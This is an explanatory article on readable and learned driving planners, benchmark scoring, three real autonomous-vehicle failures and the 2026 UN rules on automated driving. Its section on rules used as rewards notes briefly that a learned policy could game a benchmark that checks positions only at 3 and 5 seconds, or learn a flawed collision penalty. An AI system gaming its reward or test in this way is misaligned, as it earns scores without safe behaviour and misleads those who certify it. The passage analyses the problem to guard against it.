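A test driver needs a warning more than a full explanation. CW-Net gave a warning in the cyclist case, and the driver acted on it. The greater danger is that a driver who sees "close to cyclist" may relax, even though the label doesn't show whether the chosen path leaves enough room. Written reasons carry the same risk and take longer to read. A driver would do best to treat either display only as a reason for more caution.

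An engineer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis to test, which can save days of guessing. Removing the cone took minutes and disproved the driver's theory without any neural network. The display then pointed to a better theory. Engineers could also use a mismatch between sentence and path as an alarm, and *Alpamayo-R1* proposes such cross-checks while the car is driving. But at the published match of 0.83, a car that made ten plans a second would raise nearly two alarms every second, so the check is more useful for sorting recorded drives than for stopping the car.

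A certifier can't accept the planner's written reasoning or concept labels as evidence that the car is safe, regardless of the approval rules for learned systems. Intervention tests give better evidence because they measure how far the planned path moves when someone edits the written reason, removes a pedestrian or sets a concept to zero. The certifier should also ask for each concept's error rate separately, because an average could hide a complete failure to recognize bicycles. These results apply only to the software version tested, because a concept classifier reads the internal numbers of a particular trained network, and those numbers may represent something else after retraining.

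## What readable rules cost and gain in driving tests

Developers accept planners they can't fully explain because they expect these planners to handle more driving situations than written rules can. Hawke and colleagues at Wayve made this case in a short position paper, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021). They argued that automated driving had spread slowly because the behaviour planner, the software that makes driving decisions, didn't adapt quickly to new situations. In their view, perception was already good enough, but the planner resembled an expert system, a program built from specialists' rules that tends to fail in cases the specialists didn't foresee. The categories used in the rules can also fail. If the software sorts people into pedestrians and cyclists, someone pushing a bicycle fits neither, and the planner may apply the wrong rule.

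The paper reports no driving tests. It relies mostly on an analogy with language and games, where large networks had overtaken hand-built designs. For safety, the engineers wanted more than trust in the network. They wanted interpretable components around it, each designed to catch a specific failure, and a large, growing body of test evidence like that used in medicine. They left open how to revalidate a network quickly, and listed finding the cause of a failure as an unsolved problem. The cause matters because a car that runs a red light after matching it to the wrong lane needs a different fix from one that failed to detect the light in the rain.

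Engineers who prefer written rules say they can predict what the planner will do, trace a mistake to one rule, and fix that rule without retraining. A team at the University of Waterloo in Canada tried this approach on a real car.

### 346 rules on public roads

*A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes a planner with two layers. The first has 330 rules that propose manoeuvres, and the planner keeps only the most cautious type proposed. The second has 16 rules that settle the details. Suppose the car approaches a junction with a stop line while a pedestrian is on the crossing. Three first-layer rules propose driving at the speed limit, stopping at the end of the lane, and stopping at the stop line. The planner discards the proposal to drive at the speed limit because stopping is more cautious. A second-layer rule then chooses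 the stop line.

To build the rules, experts labelled 683 scenes with the correct behaviour, and an algorithm added conditions to the rules until they gave that behaviour in every scene. When the car does something wrong, the engineers find the labelled scenes that trigger the same rules. They then strip irrelevant details from the scene where the car went wrong, label it and run the algorithm again. The algorithm doesn't finish until the rules are also correct for all the old scenes, which protects against side effects. But because the most cautious proposal always wins, a new stopping rule overrides every less cautious rule wherever its conditions hold, including in situations that nobody has labelled.

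The car drove 110 km on public roads, and the safety driver intervened 58 times, or about once every 1.9 km. About 64% of the interventions happened in situations the planner wasn't designed for, mostly involving road users the system wasn't programmed to detect, such as cyclists and heavy vehicles. The other 36% came from excessive caution. The car got stuck at junctions when its tracking software couldn't distinguish a parked vehicle from one creeping forward.

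The team could therefore sort the interventions by cause, as advocates of rules would hope. Most of the causes were cases that nobody had written down, which fits Wayve's complaint. Bouchard and colleagues say their car was about as autonomous as a well-known end-to-end network from 2016, but acknowledge that the two systems faced different conditions.

### How nuPlan scores a drive

To compare planners under the same conditions, researchers mostly use nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. It runs closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what happens next. The planner receives a map and the positions of other road users, so the benchmark largely doesn't test perception. Other vehicles replay their recorded movements in the "non-reactive" version and respond to the planner's car in the "reactive" version.

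The most common test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types. Each scenario gets a score from 0 to 100, which works roughly like this:

score = 100 × (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (right direction) × (makes progress) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed limit and comfort)

The first four terms act as gates, so a car that causes a crash with another vehicle scores zero for the whole scenario, however well it drives otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all scenarios, so one extra zero lowers it by at most 0.09 points.

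In 2023, a simple rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, beat the learned planners of the time. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following another car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap, and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its target speed. When the gap shrinks to half the desired gap, the last term equals 4 and the car brakes at 3a or harder.

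PDM-Closed generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each proposal, assuming that other road users keep their current velocity, and follows the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the nuPlan benchmark, reports that rule-based planners beat purely learned ones in the first public nuPlan challenge, and that hybrids looked most promising for difficult scenarios.

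PDM-Closed had two advantages on this benchmark. It ranks its proposals with a function very close to the benchmark's score, and the other cars in the reactive tests drive by the same IDM formula that PDM-Closed uses. Neither advantage fully explains its result. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested textbook planners that don't copy the benchmark's score, and the best came within two points of PDM-Closed in reactive traffic.

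The table shows more recent results, mostly collected in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The interPlan benchmark modifies nuPlan scenes to create rarer situations, such as crashed cars blocking the road.

| Planner | Type | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner | Rule-based | 90.4 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
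| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | – |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |
| Replay of the human driver | – | 80.3 | 14.8 |

The last row doesn't measure human skill, because a replayed driver can't respond when the other cars behave differently.

GIGAFLOW shows that a purely learned policy can now beat PDM-Closed on nuPlan, the benchmark PDM-Closed was designed for. The policy learned by driving against copies of itself for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any nuPlan data. Learned planners trained on a smaller scale still trail PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) beats it on average over six nuPlan settings, by 85.6 to 84.5, but remains about five points behind on reactive Val14. Two of the six settings also use a test set that, according to Look, researchers built from scenarios that PDM-Closed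 handles poorly. Some papers compare learned planners only with one another, which can hide how far they trail hand-written rules. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports an improvement on reactive Val14 from 79.9 to 82.6, but PDM-Closed had scored 92 three years earlier with a few hand-written formulas.

### Mosaic: letting two planners compete

Le Large's team, mostly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner that already includes some rule-based processing. At every time step, Mosaic does the following:

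1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. A shared runtime checker rejects any proposal that it predicts will cause an at-fault collision within 2 seconds.
3. A formula scores the remaining proposals, and the car follows the better one.
4. If both proposals fail the check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The formula has safety and progress gates like nuPlan's, followed by a performance score:

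performance = (5 × progress + 7 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 14

Suppose two proposals pass every gate and both score 1 for comfort. The bolder one scores 0.9 for progress and 0.6 for time to collision, for an overall score of 0.76. The more cautious one scores 0.5 for progress and 1.0 for time to collision, for an overall score of 0.82, so the car follows it. An engineer can replay any decision this way to see which planner's proposal the car followed and why.

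A careful reader can also find a weakness in Mosaic's collision gate, which subtracts from 1 the share of the car's outline that overlaps the other object, whereas nuPlan's gate is all-or-nothing. A pedestrian occupying a quarter of a square metre covers only 2.5% of a car that measures 5 by 2 metres, so a trajectory that runs the person over still scores 0.975 on this gate. Few reviewers would accept that rule as written, even though the time-to-collision term would usually lower the total score and the checker would reject the trajectory once the impact was less than 2 seconds away.

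The main safety result is that at-fault collisions fell from 25 for each planner alone to 16. The team's own tests show where the improvement came from.

| Configuration | Val14, reactive | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original checks | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, original checks | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed, Mosaic's checker | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
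| FlowDrive*, Mosaic's checker | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, no checker | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| Mosaic | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

With either planner, the new checker alone accounts for almost all of the reduction in collisions. The original checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked about half as hard as the new one. Combining the planners prevented no further collisions, but it reduced the number of scenarios that scored zero for any reason. Le Large and colleagues inspected the 16 remaining collisions and attributed ten to the benchmark. Five of those ten occur in scenarios that begin when a crash is already unavoidable, and the other five involve false or unstable detections in the recorded data.

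On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54.10, 22.8% above FlowDrive*, the better of its two components. This set has only 80 scenarios, ten of each type. Using the better planner for each type would have scored about 49.6, so roughly half of the ten-point gain comes from matching the planner to the scenario type. Most of the rest comes from the crashed-car scenarios, where each planner alone scored zero and Mosaic scored 29.8. At overtaking parked vehicles, the closest match to the stopped van on the British street, Mosaic scored 26.9, barely more than FlowDrive* (26.6) but far more than PDM-Closed (9.2). Scores from other papers may not be comparable. *G2DP* (2026), for example, uses an interPlan set of 335 scenarios.

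Mosaic makes the choice between two planners' proposals readable, but not the proposals themselves. The planners' scores tied in 52.6% of time steps, and in those steps the car followed the learned planner by default.

### Busier traffic and imperfect perception

The rule-based planner PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and its high score on Val14 suggests that the test rarely requires lane changes. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues say in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough to solve most of Val14. They selected 1,000 busier scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. PDM-Closed scored 24 on these scenes, while a policy trained by self-play scored 45. PDM-Closed did better on 1,000 random scenes, scoring 64 to the learned policy's 58.

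The learned policy hardly ever caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but did so at least ten times as often in IDM traffic, and more training didn't fix this. The team's hybrid uses PDM-Closed until all 15 proposals score zero, then switches to the learned policy. The hybrid scored 57 on the busy scenes and 69 on the random ones. The simulator doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so these scores don't cover some of the simplest traffic laws.

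A rule-based planner can also improve if engineers add a manoeuvre it lacks. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) extended PDM-Closed with proposals for every lane along the route and reported a large lead over existing planners on interPlan. In one scene that required several lane changes, none of the learned planners they illustrate proposed a lane change. The Mosaic paper doesn't include the extended planner in its comparison.

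In all of these tests, the planner receives the true positions of everything around it. Look replaced only the learned planner in UniAD, an end-to-end system, with each of sixteen textbook planners, so that all of them used the same imperfect perception output. The tests ran in a simulator that renders realistic camera images. Nine of the textbook planners scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for the learned planner, and hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31. It did no better than the learned planner when other cars steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the turn.

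Swapping planners also helps locate faults. The learned planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause remains unclear. But the simulator doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, so a planner that swerves around a stationary car gets full credit even if it crosses a solid line. UniAD's planner is also old by current standards, and at least one newer learned model scores higher than the best textbook planner on the same scenarios.

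### Policies small enough to read

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) at the Georgia Institute of Technology used reinforcement learning to train small decision trees that people can read. Each branch compares one input with a threshold, for example by checking whether the car ahead is closer than 20 metres. Each end point, or leaf, contains a short formula for steering or acceleration. Training such a tree is difficult because a yes-or-no branch gives the learning algorithm no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore used the yes-or-no branches to choose actions and a smooth approximation to calculate the updates.

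On a simulated ring road with several lanes, a tree with 16 leaves and 205 parameters scored 1,280. The best neural network had 3,266 parameters and scored 1,240, and the largest had 83,458 and scored 1,012. The paper's advertised gain of up to 33% matches the tree's lead over the average of three networks, one of them very small. The tree's lead over the best network is 3%. In a lane-keeping test, a tree whose leaves used every input scored 477, nearly matching the best network's 478, while a more readable tree with one input per leaf scored 438.

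The inputs in these tests were short lists of positions and speeds, so the trees would still need a perception system.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer study of these trees, tested them on a simulated stretch of Michigan motorway. Over ten runs, a four-leaf tree with 49 parameters made no unsafe lane changes, while a four-leaf tree with 33 parameters made 30. Both are easy to read, so readability alone didn't make a tree safe.

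The longer study also tested human understanding by asking 34 people to calculate the outputs of a tree, a written version of a tree, and a neural network from a set of inputs. People were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and much faster with the tree or the text. They did about equally well with the tree and the text. But the task was arithmetic and, as in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, nobody had to judge whether the output was good. A more useful advantage for a certifier is that software can quickly find the smallest input change that would push a tree's output outside an acceptable range. The same check becomes impractical for large neural networks.

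### When a rule becomes a reward

Developers also use written rules during training to score the behaviour of planners that contain no explicit rules. *RAPiD* (2026) uses a modified version of PDM-Closed's scoring function to train a critic, a network that rates trajectories. The critic guides the planner's training and helps choose its trajectories on the road.

A network can therefore learn a flaw in the scoring rule. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds such a flaw in a benchmark that compares a planned path with paths rated by people. The benchmark checks the car's position only 3 and 5 seconds ahead, so a policy could get full marks while wandering in between. For training, the researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes a training reward that leaves out the gates for making progress and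 driving in the right direction.

Mosaic's collision gate would be risky as a training reward because a network could learn that hitting a pedestrian is penalised much less than hitting a lorry. An engineer can correct the gate in Mosaic and rerun the tests, but correcting a trained network would mean noticing the behaviour, tracing it to the reward and retraining. A certifier of a learned policy should therefore ask to see the scoring rules used in training, which are often much easier to read than the policy.

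### 4.6 hours of driving

At ten time steps a second, Val14 contains about 4.6 hours of driving. By the benchmark's count, Mosaic caused 16 collisions, or one every 17 minutes. Excluding the ten that the team blames on the benchmark, it caused one every 46 minutes. These rates don't estimate crash rates on real roads, because researchers selected the scenarios by type and the surrounding traffic follows a simple formula. But they do show that a score of 94 out of 100 doesn't mean a planner is nearly ready for approval.

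A perfect test record wouldn't show that a planner is safe either, for the same reason that a clean mileage record doesn't. With no collisions in 1,118 independent scenarios, a planner's true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 370, at 95% confidence. A larger set would help only if it included the kinds of events that could cause a collision. Harder benchmarks include some deliberately, such as interPlan's ten scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians, but their designers have to think of these events first. Wayve's engineers saw the same difficulty in hand-written rules.

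A certifier also needs to know which requirement a planner broke, and an average score can hide this. If two planners have the same score, one may brake uncomfortably in many scenarios while the other hits pedestrians in a few. The individual results are more useful, particularly if the developer can trace each failure to a rule, a forecast or a missed object and then show that the repair worked in scenarios not used to design it.

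## Three failures on the road and what a review of the logic could have caught

Investigators of real failures can often recover what the software registered, what it did next, and which rule or assumption led it to do that, none of which appears in a benchmark score. Three American cases are documented well enough in public for an outsider to ask whether someone who read the logic beforehand could have found the fault.

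### Tempe, 2018: a one-second pause before braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself along a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An Uber employee (the operator) sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit and killed her.

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame.

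| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
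| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, about 350 feet away. The software then predicted her path from her earlier positions (the tracking history) and a "goal" that depended on how it classified her. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary.

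The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's classification changed. Suppose the lidar places an object 6 metres from the car's lane, and half a second later 5.2 metres from it. The two readings give a sideways speed of 1.6 m/s, so the object will reach the lane in a little over 3 seconds. If the label changes between the readings, the software drops the first one and can't calculate the speed from the second alone.

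Keeping the history would probably not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, though only a few tenths of a second. The software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, because vehicles and bicycles normally do.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crossing and to a design that did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, although it could still predict that they would cross if it had continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their movement.

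Arizona law requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. An engineer who modelled only the first duty would produce software much like Uber's. RSS includes the second duty in its right-of-way rule.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had registered that a collision was imminent. Uber's emergency rules then applied:

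1. A situation is an emergency if avoiding a collision requires braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (a limit on jerk).
2. In an emergency, the software holds back braking for one second. It uses that time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and the operator may take over. No alarm sounds yet.
3. After that second, if braking within the two limits can prevent the collision, the car brakes as hard as they allow.
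4. If not, the car sounds an alarm and slows down gradually.

A reviewer could have worked out from the four rules alone that the third hardly ever applies. By the first rule, an emergency is already a situation that braking within the limits can't resolve. For example, a car at 19 m/s (43 mph) needs nearly 39 metres to stop within both limits. If a stationary obstacle is slightly closer than that, this counts as an emergency. After a second without braking, less than 20 metres remain, and the car would have to brake immediately at more than 9 m/s² to stop in time. Unless the obstacle moves away or the software revises its prediction, the car will never brake hard.

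In Tempe, the pause ended and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber had introduced the pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. False alarms are a problem for any runtime checker, but the pause was only part of the fault. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. That difference didn't count under the old rules, which allowed hard braking only when the car could still avoid the collision. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision by the energy transferred to the person,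 which would have favoured braking.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

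### What Uber already knew

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

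But the emergency rules were safe only if the operator was watching, and Uber had reason to doubt that. Over the previous year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. It had also recently gone from two operators per car to one.

The company had similar evidence about jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained operators for these encounters with motorised dummies, but its path prediction did not allow for jaywalking. A reviewer could have found this gap without test equipment by comparing the training course with the list of goals.

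The changing labels would have been harder to find by reading the logic. A reviewer could have asked what happens to the tracking history when a label changes, but would have needed recorded drives to learn how often labels changed. A simple test would be to replay the same positions twice, once with a steady label and once with a changing one, and compare the predicted paths.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept each object's history when its label changed. Uber also added crossing the road as a possible goal, removed the pause, and allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so it had not shown that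 the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane, operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The driverless car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She was seriously injured but survived.

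Cruise described the relevant rule in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. According to the filing, the car would often pull out of traffic after a collision but would sometimes stay where it stopped, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit, and how severe the impact seemed.

This rule is easy to read, and it is sensible because a car that stops in a live lane after a minor scrape may cause a second crash. But it depends on a correct description of the collision, which the car did not have. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The car then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful"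 after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors from the same analysis: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

A proof that the car always pulls over after a side impact would have been valid that night, and a runtime checker using the same collision data would also have approved the manoeuvre.

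A reviewer could still have found the weakness by assuming that each input was wrong and following the rule to its result. If the car mistakes a side impact for a frontal one, it stays put and blocks a lane. If it mistakes a frontal impact with a person for a side impact, it may drive off with that person in front of it or underneath. The second mistake is so much worse that the car should need strong evidence before it moves at all. One way to write that requirement is:

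moving after a collision → every person tracked just before it is clear of the car

The car had been tracking the pedestrian, so this condition would have kept it still if the software had lost track of her, but not if the software had placed her somewhere else with high confidence. The condition would also make the car block traffic more often, for instance when a bystander walks out of view after a minor collision, and someone would have to decide how long the car should wait for help.

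Reviewers could have identified the danger without foreseeing that another driver would throw a pedestrian into the car's path, which few would have predicted. The recall filing describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of the car, and a person may end up there after almost any frontal impact.

Regulators also had trouble learning what had happened. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the department, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash. Cruise repeats this allegation in its statement on the findings. Cruise filed the recall on 7 November, according to NHTSA.

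### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. This rule is easier to translate into logic than a duty to be considerate.

Waymo's explanation of why its cars broke this law is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its system to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The failure then went like this:

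1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. Partly because of the new prediction method, the system concluded that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It moved off to get out of the way, and passed the bus while the signals were still on.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably already happened.

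Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. In rulebook terms, the fix corrected the order of two priorities, but the recall report doesn't specify whether engineers had written the original order as a rule or the system had learned it.

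Published counts of the incidents measure different things. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November 2025. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email in which NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would meet the district's request to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that the district's count had reached about two dozen by January, none of them collisions. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. At two million miles a week, 12 citations come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed, but none of these counts includes how many stopped buses the cars met.

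### After the fix

The incidents continued. The best-documented one happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, nearly two months after Waymo had finished installing the fix. According to the preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a question to a remote assistant, an employee in Michigan who advises cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop.

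The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant gave the wrong answer, or whether the car could have rejected it. It does show that the car could base its actions partly on a person's answer. A rule to stay stopped while the signals are on gives no protection if the system accepts the assistant's mistaken "No". A reviewer should therefore treat remote assistance as part of the driving system and ask what happens when the assistant is wrong.

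A Waymo car passed another loading school bus in Austin on 25 March, and the NTSB added the incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, had already concluded that the recall did not fully solve the problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

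In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. It has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many there were. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that the incidents have stopped, because a citation requires someone to report or record the violation.

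Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two other faults, including failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The hand-signal fault resembles the bus problem, but saying they share a cause would be a guess.

A reviewer could have caught the original fault by writing down the two aims, not impeding a bus and remaining stopped for it, and asking which takes priority. But the feature had been in the software for some time before the new prediction method exposed the conflict, so a reviewer who tested an earlier release might have seen the car wait correctly behind every bus. Only repeating the school-bus tests on the August release could have revealed the change before the public encountered it. The recall report mentions validation of the fix, but no such test of the August release.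 Because an update can expose an existing fault, authorities also have reason to keep monitoring a system after they approve it.

### Different faults, different reviews

Uber's rules were clear but wrong. Formal verification would not have helped by itself, because a tool checking whether the car always waits one second before emergency braking would have confirmed that it does. Someone had to object to the requirement itself. Cruise's rule was reasonable, but reviewers needed to test it with false information. Nobody disputed the law in Waymo's case, but reviewers needed to check whether each new version of the whole system, including its remote staff, still obeyed it. Reading the rules would have exposed most of Uber's problem in Tempe, less of Cruise's in San Francisco, and only the conflict of priorities in Waymo's case.

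Three cases are too few to show how often a review of the logic would prevent a crash. This section includes them because investigators or companies published an intelligible account of what went wrong, and that way of choosing cases favours systems with explicit labels, rules and priorities. If a learned policy fails and nobody can reconstruct why, the case is unlikely to appear here, so these three probably make review look more effective than it is. Hindsight has the same effect, since a reviewer in 2017 would have read about Uber's one-second pause among hundreds of other design decisions.

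The school-bus incidents are also a poor measure of Waymo's overall safety. According to Waymo's own figures, reported in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, its cars have 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

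## What approval authorities inspect: the UN regulation of 2026 and Tesla's application in Europe

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so outsiders often examine a car's decisions only after a crash. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority must approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale (type approval), so officials must decide in advance what to ask for.

Approval authorities will soon have an international text to work from. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two instruments on automated driving systems. They share a technical foundation but differ in legal force.

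### Who is bound, and when

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. Countries that apply the regulation must recognise one another's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. An approval granted in the Netherlands would therefore also count in Japan.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It is a template with no legal force of its own. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member should start a process to bring all or part of it into national law, and give written reasons if it finds it can't.

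The template has existed since the vote, but the regulation becomes binding later. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. The regulation takes effect six months after that, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as about one month.

China published its own mandatory standard on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes vehicle regulations, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate had told the UN working group that the national rules build on the template and add more detail.

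The United States will probably not copy the UN regulation. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while the UN text sets no numerical performance thresholds. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and plans to take comments until July 2027.

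### The competent and careful driver

Both instruments require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive no worse than a "competent and careful" person would, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

Engineers who formalise traffic law have to replace open-ended standards like this one with numbers, but the UN's negotiators kept the phrase and left manufacturers to interpret it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation, under which manufacturers should describe how they determine and apply the concept. They may use several methods, and none is preferred over the others.

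The choice of method can decide whether a car passes. One manufacturer might compare its cars' crash rate with that of all human drivers. Another might model an attentive driver's reactions and check whether that driver would have avoided each simulated crash. Suppose a third of serious crashes involve drink, drugs or a phone, but such driving accounts for a negligible share of the distance driven. A car that matches the average rate of serious crashes then has 1.5 times as many per mile as sober, attentive drivers, who are presumably the regulation's intended benchmark.

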